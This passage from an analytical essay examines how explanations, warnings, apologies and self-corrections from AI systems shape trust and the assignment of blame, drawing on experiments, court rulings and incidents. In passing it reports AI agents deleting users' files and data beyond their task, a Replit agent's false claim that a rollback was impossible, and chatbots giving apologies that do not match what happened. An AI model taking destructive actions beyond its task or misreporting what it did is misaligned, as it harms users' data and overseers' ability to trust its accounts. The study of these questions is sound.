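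The process that produced the deletion command also produced every harmless command the agent had ever run, so citing that process does not explain the failure. Gravity does not explain a plane crash for the same reason, since it also acts on every plane that lands safely. To explain the failure, an investigator has to find something that was different this time or something that would have prevented the loss.

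A little probability theory makes the point exact. Suppose an investigator is comparing two possible causes of a deletion, a misleading folder name (A) and an instruction to work quickly (B). New evidence E changes the odds between them according to Bayes' rule:

odds of A over B after E = odds before E × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

If E is the statement that the agent predicts likely words, its probability is 1 under both causes. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. E tells the investigator how the machine works, but doesn't help explain the failure.

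The statement becomes informative when it includes what made the words likely. For example, someone can test the claim "The command became likely after the agent read a file containing a powerful token" by running the task many times with and without the file. If the agent deletes the volume in 30 of 100 runs with the file and in 2 of 100 without it, the file made the deletion more likely.

Chance can also be part of the explanation, because the software does not always choose the most likely token. Given identical input, an agent might delete a folder in one run and ask the user about it in the next. Yet this randomness makes an eventual failure easier to foresee. If an agent has a 1% chance of issuing a destructive command in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such command in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company that plans thousands of runs can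 therefore expect a failure, even though nobody can predict which run will fail.

### Three predictions about blame

Explanations that describe the AI as a probability engine should reduce blame for the AI itself. They could also turn readers' attention to the companies, or make the failure look like bad luck. The Path Model of Blame allows for both, depending on whether readers think the companies should have expected such an output.

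Third, the user may get the blame. If everybody knows that a chatbot only predicts text, anyone who relies on it without checking has been careless. Some programmers who discussed PocketOS on Hacker News reasoned this way about Crane.

An experiment could distinguish between these predictions by having people rate each party's responsibility on a separate scale. The closest result comes from the farm experiment by Hindennach and colleagues, in which the researchers' technical description of the AI's calculations made no clear difference to how responsible readers held the AI.

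### Teaching people about next-word prediction

Chen and colleagues tested whether people's views of AI change when they learn how it generates text. They made three videos, each under five minutes and based on one of Dennett's stances. One presented language models as machines and explained next-word prediction. Another presented them as tools and gave advice on using them, and a third presented them as companions that understand people and care about them. In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialised knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

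The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. People who watched the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, attributed about as much of a mind to language models as people who watched no video.

Ratings of emotional capacities and of bodily ones, such as feeling tired, may not have fallen because they were already low, averaging 1.75 and 1.12 across all groups. But cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, averaged 4.60, so those ratings had plenty of room to fall. Participants may have seen no conflict between predicting words and reasoning, which would be a sensible view if a system can be accurately described at more than one level.

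People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48) and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. A company that explains its chatbot in statistical terms may therefore gain goodwill.

Chen and colleagues measured reliance in a second study in August 2025. They gave 604 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of the responses contradicted themselves. One said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving was banned there. Overall, participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos did not significantly change this figure.

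The machine video did help a little when Theta contradicted itself. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the inconsistent responses, compared with an average of 62% across all groups. But a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, and knowing that a model predicts words does not reveal the error in an answer that is wrong but consistent. Chen and colleagues did not measure blame, and Theta's mistakes harmed nobody.

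### Plain descriptions and trust

Critics of humanlike language often argue that it makes people trust AI too much, so plain technical language should reduce trust. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 participants. The study used 16 invented products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two health apps, and each product had a humanlike and a plain description. A restaurant app "knows your preferences" in one version and "encodes your preferences" in the other. Every participant saw all eight pairs, each with one product described in humanlike terms and the other in plain terms, and chose which product in each pair to trust.

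The wording had no overall effect. When participants thought of themselves as users, they chose the humanlike description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a 51% to 49% split that chance could easily produce. The result was almost the same when they judged which product would give its users better output. One of the researchers, Emily Bender, is a prominent critic of humanlike descriptions of AI, so the team's own views are unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

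Some products were exceptions. Participants tended to prefer humanlike descriptions of personal assistants, but in one of the two rounds they preferred plain descriptions of military drones. They also preferred a plain description of one legal program but a humanlike description of a competing one. With so many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance. The participants' comments suggest that they thought more about the stakes, such as whether a self-driving vehicle carried goods or people, than about how the product was described.

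A few comments revealed a problem with plain language. The plain description of an e-mail assistant replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and one participant who chose that version wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal program, believing it did not use neural networks, but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". Inie and colleagues do not say how common such misunderstandings were, but the comments show how a technically accurate description can create false confidence. Someone who reads that "a pattern-matching program" deleted a database may not realise that they use the same kind of system at work.

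The study measured which product people chose on first impression, and none of the products had failed. A plain account might matter more after a failure, when people want to know what went wrong.

### A tool that people still hold responsible

People may still hold an AI responsible even when they agree that it is a tool. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) uses a story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches with right of way. In different versions, an AI assistant warns the driver by voice, warns the driver by vibrating the steering wheel, or is switched off, and the story ends in a crash or a narrow escape. The 746 participants in the main study rated the driver and the assistant on scales from −100 to 100.

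When there was a crash, participants rated the AI's responsibility 47 points higher if it had been switched on, and the driver's 28 points lower. They still rated the driver's responsibility 68 points higher than the AI's. When the driver avoided the crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher if it had been switched on, which made it equal to the driver's. Participants in every version nevertheless described the AI as a tool.

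Longin and colleagues then gave 194 people the crash story with a warning device that did not use AI. Participants did not rate this device as more responsible when it was switched on. This suggests that the label "AI" is enough for people to consider a tool responsible. The evidence that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker, because the driver's rating also fell by 17 points with the ordinary device. The researchers treat that fall as statistically insignificant, but the second study had far fewer participants than the first and might have missed a real effect.

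The AI received more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. In Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, Bahrami suggests that people relax their standards when no harm occurs, which makes it easier to credit a machine. This would fit Stuart and Kneer's hypothesis that people look for a responsible human when an AI causes harm. Voice and vibration made no difference, but each conveyed only a brief warning. Deroy expects people to see more of a person in a chatbot such as ChatGPT, because "the richer the interaction, the easier it is to anthropomorphize".

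None of the three research groups tested a chatbot that failed and then described itself as a text predictor. The narrator in the videos explained prediction in general, the product descriptions came before any failure, and the driving assistant gave no explanation. A disclaimer from the chatbot could have a different effect. Some readers might take "I only predict likely words" as candour, and others as an excuse that the developer had trained it to give. A direct test would show people the same failure with this disclaimer, with a disclaimer from the company, or with no explanation, and then ask how responsible the AI, the companies and the user each were.

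### Mechanistic explanations of human wrongdoing

Psychologists have studied a similar question about people for much longer. In *Explaining Away Responsibility* (2005), students and suburban residents read about bad behaviour caused either by something bodily, such as a chemical imbalance, or by the person's experiences, such as having abusive parents. They excused the behaviour more when its cause was bodily.

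*Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments* (Allen, Vold and colleagues, 2019) examined whether neurobiological evidence can reduce punishment and increase confinement at the same time. In the study, 330 Americans acted as the judge of a man guilty of sexual assault. Some read that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses, some that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, and some that he was healthy. Participants could recommend up to four years in prison, followed by up to four years of involuntary hospital treatment.

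| Explanation | Average prison term |
|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.95 years |
| Psychological disorder | 1.65 years |
| No disorder | 2.49 years |

Participants also gave the man longer terms in hospital for the tumour than for the psychological diagnosis. Allen and colleagues found that views about what he deserved, and about a duty to give him medical care, explained the results better than the idea that participants thought him less guilty but more dangerous, which had little support.

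If people treated machines in the same way, a deflationary account would lead them to blame the AI less and support restricting it more. That combination would be useful, but the research does not firmly support expecting it. Allen and colleagues list earlier studies in which brain evidence reduced punishment, increased it or had no effect, and researchers have since failed to reproduce some of the reductions.

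The effect may not transfer to language models, because they all predict words, whereas a tumour distinguishes the defendant from most other people. The human equivalent of "it predicted likely words" is "his neurons fired", which is true of everything people do. The legal scholar Stephen Morse calls it the "fundamental psycholegal error" to excuse someone merely because their behaviour had a physical cause, since all behaviour does.

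*Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior* proposes that brain explanations may also work by making an act seem outside conscious control. People normally assume that an adult has this control, so evidence of a tumour gives them reason to doubt it. They assume much less control in a chatbot. In the second study by Chen and colleagues, ratings for a group of capacities that included free will, intentions and self-awareness averaged only 2.2 out of 7. Telling readers that the AI cannot choose freely therefore adds little if they never thought it could.

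The third difference is that somebody built the AI, so people who excuse a chatbot can still blame its developer or deployer. Participants who excused the defendant had no obvious alternative to blame, because nobody designed his tumour.

Some findings about people may carry over more easily. *Common Sense Beliefs about the Central Self, Moral Character, and the Brain* describes research in which people accepted in the abstract that a fully determined world would excuse wrongdoing, but did not excuse it in concrete cases. Similarly, a user may agree that a text predictor can't be blamed and still be angry with one that deleted their files. *Self-serving beliefs about science* proposes that people are more open to scientific explanations of their own bad deeds than of other people's. If the same applies to products, a company will find "it's just statistics" more convincing when its own AI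 fails than when a competitor's does.

### "Hallucination" and "bullshit"

People usually call a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". The article in Scientific American argues that this word hides who is to blame and that "bullshit" would be better, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Macbeth hallucinates a dagger because his normally reliable eyesight has failed, but when ChatGPT invents a court case, the process that produces its text has worked as usual. The article concludes that ChatGPT produces bullshit even when what it says is true.

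The comparison with Macbeth is good because "hallucination" suggests an occasional fault in a system that otherwise perceives the world. A user who believes this may check only the answers that look strange. But if the same process produces true and false sentences, the user has to check the plausible answers too.

But the argument understates how much the truth affects what chatbots say. Developers now train models partly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which makes correct outputs more likely. An agent can also run a command and read the result.

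The article claims that treating a program as an agent may shift blame away from its users or programmers, but it offers no evidence that the word "hallucination" has this effect. Experiments have not clearly shown that describing an AI as an agent reduces blame on its makers. The word "hallucination" could even reduce blame on the AI itself, since people rarely blame a person for what they did while hallucinating.

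"Bullshit" is also an odd choice for anyone who wants to avoid treating AI as an agent, because it is usually an accusation against a speaker who ought to care about the truth. The article says that ChatGPT cannot care, but also that it is "trying to produce humanlike text" and is "just bullshitting". A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT is dishonest. The sentence "ChatGPT made up the case, and the lawyers filed it without checking" uses neither term and identifies the people who could have prevented the harm. Adding what OpenAI had told users about such errors would make it more complete.

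### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many companies attach a general warning to their chatbots, often a short deflationary account of the AI. OpenAI warned in its terms that errors may occur "given the probabilistic nature of machine learning", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. Such a warning encourages people to conclude that users are responsible for checking the chatbot's answers.

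In *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, Boyd (2026) rejects that conclusion with an analogy. A friend confidently gives you directions to a new restaurant and adds, "I'm only human, and none of us are perfect." The directions are wrong, and the friend says you should have checked them. Boyd thinks the friend still owes you an apology, because a general reminder that people make mistakes does not cancel responsibility for a particular statement.

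The friend's remark applies equally to good and bad directions, so it does not help you decide whether to trust these ones. "It predicted likely words" fails as an explanation for the same reason. If the friend had instead said, "I've never been there, so check the street name," you would know what to check, and the friend could fairly expect you to do it.

Boyd was responding to a German case in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google argued that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected this defence and issued a temporary injunction. It held that a statement's author is normally still liable for it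 even if readers could disprove it through further research. It also said that the summaries would be much less useful if people generally regarded them as unreliable.

The court partly accepted the deflationary account, describing an opinion from an AI as "the result of an algorithm" and not as anyone's conviction. It reasoned that Google's summaries therefore had a weaker claim to protection as free speech, and it held Google liable because the company alone controlled the algorithms. So a reader can agree that an AI is only a mechanism and, for that reason, hold the company that runs it responsible.

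The ruling's implications for prominent warnings are less clear. Boyd writes that Google relied on a notice below its results telling users to double-check, but Vetrugno reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the summary carried no visible warning that it might be unreliable. Boyd quotes the notice Google displayed when he wrote in July, which may not have appeared with the disputed summaries. Google has also said the decision is not final.

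An American court gave more weight to warnings in its May 2025 decision in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI suggested its outputs could never really count as factual assertions because they were "probabilistic". This confuses how a sentence was produced with what it means, since "He embezzled the money" is an accusation however the words were chosen.

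The court did not need to go that far, because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. The journalist had seen repeated warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and established within 90 minutes that the claim was false. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. These facts make the case a poor guide to what happens when a reader believes the output. American law on the question is still developing, and in July 2026 Google was ordered to defend a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

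Walters had also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew the system would make things up. The court rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every error, however much care the developer took. A warning shows that a company foresaw mistakes of some kind. But to blame the company for a particular mistake, people also need to know what it could reasonably have done to prevent it. They can't learn that from "AI can make mistakes" or "it predicts likely words."

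Warnings also cannot protect people who never see them. The Munich publishers had not asked Google's AI anything, and being careful would not have stopped other people from reading that they ran scams. Those readers could have checked, but The Decoder notes that users almost never click on the sources in AI Overviews. Clicking might not have helped much either, because in an analysis by the start-up Oumi, the linked pages failed to support 56% of the correct answers. Users could not have reliably told true answers from false ones by checking the links.

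## What apologies and confessions do to trust

An apology, unlike a warning, comes after a chatbot makes a mistake, when the user knows that something went wrong and has to decide whether to keep trusting the chatbot. A confession says what the speaker did and accepts blame for it. An apology usually also expresses regret, promises change and offers to put things right. Chatbots write both fluently, but parts of an apology require more than words.

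### The parts of an apology

The philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of a *categorical apology*, his term for the weightiest kind. Among other things, the speaker gets the facts right, has the standing to accept blame, doesn't apologise for a small wrong to avoid admitting a larger one, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to reform. Smith treats the list as a benchmark, so an apology can lack several features and still be real. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) compares chatbots' apologies with this list.

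| Part | What a chatbot can do | What depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | List its actions, if it has the record | Checking the list against the record |
| Accepting blame | Write "this was my fault" | Answering for the failure as a developer, deployer or user |
| Expressing regret | Write "I'm sorry" | Feeling regret, as far as anyone has shown |
| Promising change | Avoid the error later in the conversation, or save a note for next time | Changing the training, permissions or safeguards |
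| Making repair | Correct an answer or restore a file, if it has access | Paying compensation |

The PocketOS agent's confession covered only the first two parts, but a promise to change would have added little. A model's internal numbers do not normally change during a conversation, so a promise in one chat has no effect on the next unless the software carries it over. Even then, it would only add another written instruction to those the agent already had.

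### Whether a chatbot can apologise

Magnus and colleagues argue that no chatbot can truly apologise. They treat an apology as an act, not just a statement. When an umpire calls a player out, the call puts the player out, but only because the umpire has the authority to make it. Similarly, an apology works only if the speaker has the right capacities and social standing.

One of these capacities is having an attitude of one's own to express. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of people writing "I", but repeating someone else's "I am angry" does not make the speaker angry. Another capacity is moral agency. Someone who accepts an apology treats the speaker as accountable and able to keep a commitment. According to Magnus and colleagues, a chatbot that performs better after apologising has not had a change of heart.

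They also consider whether users could benefit from pretending that a chatbot is sorry. People already use pretence to learn about the world. A friend can direct you to a star by mentioning Orion's belt, though neither of you believes there is a hunter in the sky. Treating a chatbot's statements as testimony can work the same way, because the statements are about real things. But if you pretend that a chatbot feels remorse, you learn only about an imaginary chatbot.

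Their examples show that a chatbot's apology may have little to do with what happened. A user opened a new conversation with Microsoft Copilot and complained that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry" without knowing what the answer was. Google's Gemini attributed its assumption that a surgeon was male to "a subconscious bias on my part", though it has no subconscious.

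Part of the argument relies on the claim that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which philosophers dispute. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think language models probably have something like beliefs. But the conclusion about apologies could hold without that claim. A system might have a belief about which file it deleted and still be unable to feel regret or commit itself to anything.

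One reply is that users often don't need a true apology. "My last answer was wrong" is useful to someone about to act on the answer, whether or not the chatbot feels sorry. Magnus and colleagues partly accept this. They think future chatbots could produce useful apologies if they apologised only for real errors, expressed more remorse for serious ones and credibly signalled that they would avoid similar mistakes. If a chatbot apologises whenever someone complains, as ChatGPT did for recommending a giraffe as chief executive, its apology is no evidence that it made a mistake.

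### Which apologies people prefer

The same three philosophers worked with researchers at IBM and the University at Albany on *Who's Sorry Now*, the experiment on chatbot apologies. The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice, who caught it making three mistakes. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented a research article, and suggested nursing or teaching as a career when Alice said she liked solving problems.

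For each mistake, participants compared three apologies written by the researchers, two at a time, and chose the better of each pair. The *rote* apology was only "I'm sorry", the *explanatory* one added a cause, and the *empathic* one described how the mistake might affect Alice. The chatbot then corrected the mistake in the same way after each apology.

| Mistake | Ranking, from most to least preferred | How clear the differences were |
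|---|---|---|
| Wrong time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All clear |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic clearly first, the other two close |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None clear |

Explanatory apologies did best overall, and about half of the people who chose them said they liked having an explanation. But when the apology for the career advice attributed it to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, some participants thought the chatbot was justifying sexism or shifting the blame. Others found the empathic apologies patronising or insincere.

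The chatbot gave a deflationary explanation for the invented article, saying that it made mistakes because it generated responses from patterns in its training data "without realtime verification". Participants did not clearly prefer this to a bare "I'm sorry". This is some evidence that people do not find it especially satisfying when a chatbot that has failed describes itself as a pattern-matcher, although the study did not measure whether the description changed whom they blamed.

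People who wanted to understand and control chatbots tended to choose explanations, while those who enjoyed chatting with them tended to choose empathy. Surprisingly, participants who attributed less agency to chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, so someone can like a warm apology without believing that the chatbot has a rich mind. The researchers suggest that these participants value a show of consideration because they see the chatbot as lacking human capacities.

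These preferences do not show that any apology restores trust, because every participant saw all three kinds of apology, Alice always ended up satisfied, and every version included one. Participants said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave a wrong time than after it showed bias or invented an article. The kind of mistake therefore affected trust, but the study cannot show whether the kind of apology did.

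### Blaming the code or the people behind it

Participants also rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their actions at an average of 2.5 out of 7. In about 39% of the written explanations, they described a chatbot as programmed code that cannot act by itself. "Chatbots are nothing more than an elaborate set of code," one wrote. In about 31%, they pointed to the people who make or use chatbots, and in 30% they said that a machine has no consciousness.

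The researchers conclude that many participants distinguished the code, the programmer and the company rather than seeing "the system" as a single thing. Their published categories only partly support this. One covers the code, but another combines all the humans, including users, and none is specifically for companies.

The comments about particular mistakes are more informative about blame. About 12% of comments on the biased advice mentioned how the AI was programmed, 9% its training data and 10% what the user had done. About 12% of comments on the wrong time mentioned the user. So some people held Alice partly responsible, although the chatbot had admitted the error and apologised to her.

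The researchers ask how people would react if an apology blamed the code, the programmer or the company instead of the training data, but did not test this. They cite an experiment by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machinelike agents regained more by blaming something external. If this holds for today's chatbots, a company whose chatbot says "I" would have a commercial reason to train it to accept blame, even for failures that began with the company's own decisions.

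### When a chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, measured trust after a mistake more directly. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that said Italian was its favourite cuisine. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group read a correction on a web page, another received it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third received it from Drew. The analysis covers about 102 of the participants, who rated Drew on seven-point scales.

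| Source of the correction | Trust in Drew | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, and chance could easily explain the differences in the last column. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew about 0.8 points higher on trust and expertise than the other groups did. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging the chatbot's credibility.

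The experiment cannot rule out that the mistake damaged trust, because participants did not rate Drew before it and no group talked to a version of Drew that made no mistake. Self-correction might have prevented a loss of trust, repaired part of it or even increased trust. It also gave Drew a chance to present good evidence and discuss it with the user, which alone could have raised the expertise ratings.

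The extra credibility was undeserved in this experiment. Drew made the same kinds of mistake in every group and had not discovered any of them, and the researchers decided who would correct them. Yet one participant took Drew's correction to mean that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", and others saw it as honesty. In the group that heard from Dr. Kerry, one person decided that Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". These participants were judging Drew's character by the researchers' choice of messenger.

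Outside the laboratory, a self-correction can be a good sign, because a system that checks its answers is more useful than one that doesn't. If the user found the error first and the chatbot merely agreed, the user deserves the credit. Even an unprompted correction reveals only an error the system caught. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and corrects two without prompting. The user is better off, but still has eight wrong answers and can't tell from the corrections which ones they are.

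Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more. This was not true in the other groups. Sen and Lee recommend building rapport so that later corrections work better. But all the corrections in their study were true, and rapport might make false ones more persuasive too.

Drew also made only one mistake. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. In another study they cite, people who saw that a system had improved came to trust it more than they had at the start.

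### A "robot" and a "mister"

In real conversations, users often have to find the error themselves and then argue about it. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis in linguistics, examines 24 such conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real chats. The title comes from a user who asked ChatGPT for a laptop's driver page and kept getting wrong links. The user called ChatGPT a "robot", as if complaining about a faulty product, and "mister", as if it owed them an answer.

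ChatGPT apologised and suggested, plausibly, that "the link may have changed since I last checked", but according to Erdal, it had never checked the link.

Erdal describes four ways users respond to errors. They contradict the chatbot with what they know, test it with questions they can already answer, ask it to confirm a suspected cause, or complain to it directly. Someone who asks "Did you hallucinate?" treats the chatbot as both faulty and able to report on its own fault. Erdal calls chatbots "socioinstruments" because users treat them as something between a malfunctioning tool and a person who must answer for their conduct.

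The chatbot's replies reinforce this. Erdal calls it "performative accountability" when a chatbot mirrors the user's approach and answers an accusation with a reply that sounds accountable. The thesis cannot show how common this is, because Erdal searched specifically for complaints and repeated apologies and analysed only six conversations in detail.

Users who do this need not believe that the chatbot has a mind. Erdal describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which people asked a supposed therapist about their personal problems and received random "yes" or "no" answers. They still found reasons behind the answers because they interpreted them as they would in any conversation. A user who knows that a chatbot predicts text may interpret its confession out of the same habit.

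### Claude's confession to a law professor

In early November 2026, William Baude, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Sina's Chinese news report *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Before Baude noticed anything wrong, Claude wrote that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and his class notes from 2023. It said the files were still missing and asked whether he could recover them through Dropbox or wanted it to try. Baude recovered them all through Dropbox.

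This message was useful whether or not Claude can feel regret. Claude sent it without having been accused, named the lost files and suggested a possible fix. Baude could check its main claims in the folder and in Dropbox's version history.

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quoted Claude in its headline as saying "I deleted your files through my own carelessness" and called it a "humbled agent". Just before that, Claude had said "You're right to be angry", which suggests it was replying to a complaint. Baude could confirm that the files were gone, but not that carelessness was the reason.

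*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude used or how it accessed his files. Claude may have misread the instruction, its file tools may have had a bug, or it may have had broader permissions than anyone intended. The word "carelessness" suggests that a more careful agent would solve the problem, but Baude might have needed better tools or narrower permissions.

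Translation also changed the confession. In PC Format's Polish report, *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), Claude says that the files could not be restored, while in Sina's version it says that they had not been restored yet. The latter is more plausible because Claude went on to ask about Dropbox. The Polish version makes Claude's account seem false, like the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible.

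According to Sina, Baude hoped his story would remind people of the risks of letting agents change their files and of the need for backups. Like Crane, he published an AI's confession and used it to argue for better precautions.

### ChatGPT's "self-report"

The mother who asked ChatGPT to "self-report what went wrong" in 2025 received a confession. Even if the chat contained the encouragement that ChatGPT admitted to, the reply could not show that it had caused her son's delusions or made them worse. Establishing that would require evidence about his health before and during the conversations, and about what else was happening in his life.

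The confession also raises Smith's question of standing. ChatGPT wrote as the party at fault, but it could not speak for OpenAI, which trained it and chose its safeguards. An apology for encouraging delusions can therefore describe the messages accurately but leave out the company's decisions. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that treating chatbots as responsible draws attention away from developers, who design them to be friendly and agreeable so that people use them for longer. Their concern is reasonable, but they offer no evidence that this confession had that effect. A reader could equally see the confession as a reason to investigate OpenAI.

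Williams and Tobin-Miyaji do not name the man or quote ChatGPT's reply, so readers cannot compare its admissions with what it had told him. To judge ChatGPT's part in his illness, readers would need the original messages, including any in which it questioned his beliefs or urged him to get help.

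## Where the blame goes among companies, users and victims

An AI cannot pay compensation or tighten its own permissions, so victims gain little if people blame only the AI. Critics of chatbot confessions worry about this because they assume that blaming an AI reduces the blame on the people behind it. Experiments support that assumption only in some circumstances, and the results depend partly on how researchers ask about blame.

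### Whether blaming an AI excuses people

Joo found that companies received less responsibility when an AI seemed more human, but only in studies where the shares had to add up to 100%. When people rate each party separately, involving an AI can increase the total blame. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) gave 298 people a story about a patient who talks to a therapist and harms herself a few hours later. The therapist was either a chatbot or a man. Participants rated how much they blamed the therapist, the founder who had designed the chatbot or trained the man, and the clinician who had recommended the service. They blamed the chatbot about as much as the man, but blamed the three parties more in total when the therapist was a chatbot.

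When the therapist behaved coldly, participants blamed Ben far more than the founder who trained him, but they did not clearly blame BeBetter more than its founder. One participant wrote that the founder "should have trained the software better before playing with people's lives".

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues (2024) found a similar link between blame for an AI and blame for its makers. They asked 501 people to imagine giving a friend a poisonous mushroom that an app had classified as edible. Participants who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a correlation of 0.63). Blame for the AI was unrelated to self-blame (0.01). If people were using the AI as a scapegoat, those who blamed it most should have blamed themselves or the developers less.

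Other research did find a trade-off. *Who's to Blame? Blame Attribution in Autonomous Human-Machine Interactions* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and were no more lenient towards one than the other. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

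This is hard to reconcile with Dawtry and Callan's accident reports, in which blame for the managers hardly changed when the word "robot" replaced "machine". The stories may explain the difference, because readers learn nothing new about what a manager did when a machine is called a robot, whereas learning that one of two independent agents broke the rules gives them a reason to think the other's conduct mattered less. A chatbot's confession may therefore reduce blame for a company only if readers think they have learned something new from it about the company's conduct, for example that the company gave a clear instruction and the AI ignored it.

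The trade-off in the study by Meier and colleagues also worked in reverse, so an explanation that blames the user could take blame off the AI. Drivers seem especially exposed to this. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of semi-automated cars with almost 5,000 participants, in which people blamed the human driver more than the car when both had made mistakes.

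### Mock jurors and the AI's share

When a court divides fault, the shares must add up to 100%, and none can go to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment to find out how people reassign the AI's share once they learn this. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through an online platform and taught them three tests for legal fault. A party was at fault if it had acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and reasonable observers could have foreseen harm of that kind.

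Each participant judged two of four stories written by the researchers. In every story, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. The table shows how often participants gave the AI itself some fault.

| Story | What happened | Judgments that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan faked an influencer's voice, once with AI and otherwise with ordinary software, and a scammer used a recording to trick her husband | 15.6% |
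| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI's warning to see a doctor and followed a friend's advice to fast | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's novel to an AI, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | An AI asked to speed up a restaurant's website deleted a shop's data from the server they shared | 37.1% |

Thirty-six percent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story, and they did so in 97 of 389 judgments. In their comments on the data loss, participants viewed the same AI differently. One who gave it 65% of the fault wrote that it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first" and assigned no separate blame to the company. Another gave it 35%, but added that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

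The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user. They call the shift of some of the AI's share to the victim or the user *blame leakage*, and they measure it in two ways. Let V, D and U be the shares of the victim, deployer and user, with 1 and 2 marking the first and second answers, and let *a* be the AI's share in the first answer.

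Absolute leakage = (V2 − V1) + (U2 − U1) = *a* − (D2 − D1)

Proportional leakage = (V2 − V1 × 100/(100 − *a*)) + (U2 − U1 × 100/(100 − *a*))

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, so it counts any net increase for the victim and user as leakage. The proportional measure accounts for rescaling, since all three remaining percentages must rise if the AI's share disappears and everyone else keeps the same relative share.

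Three participants gave the same first answer about the manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI's share, the other three are divided by 0.85 and become about 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the user. The participants' second answers were quite different.

| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
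|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | About −8 |
| Rescaled everyone | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | About 0 |
| Moved fault to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | About 17 |

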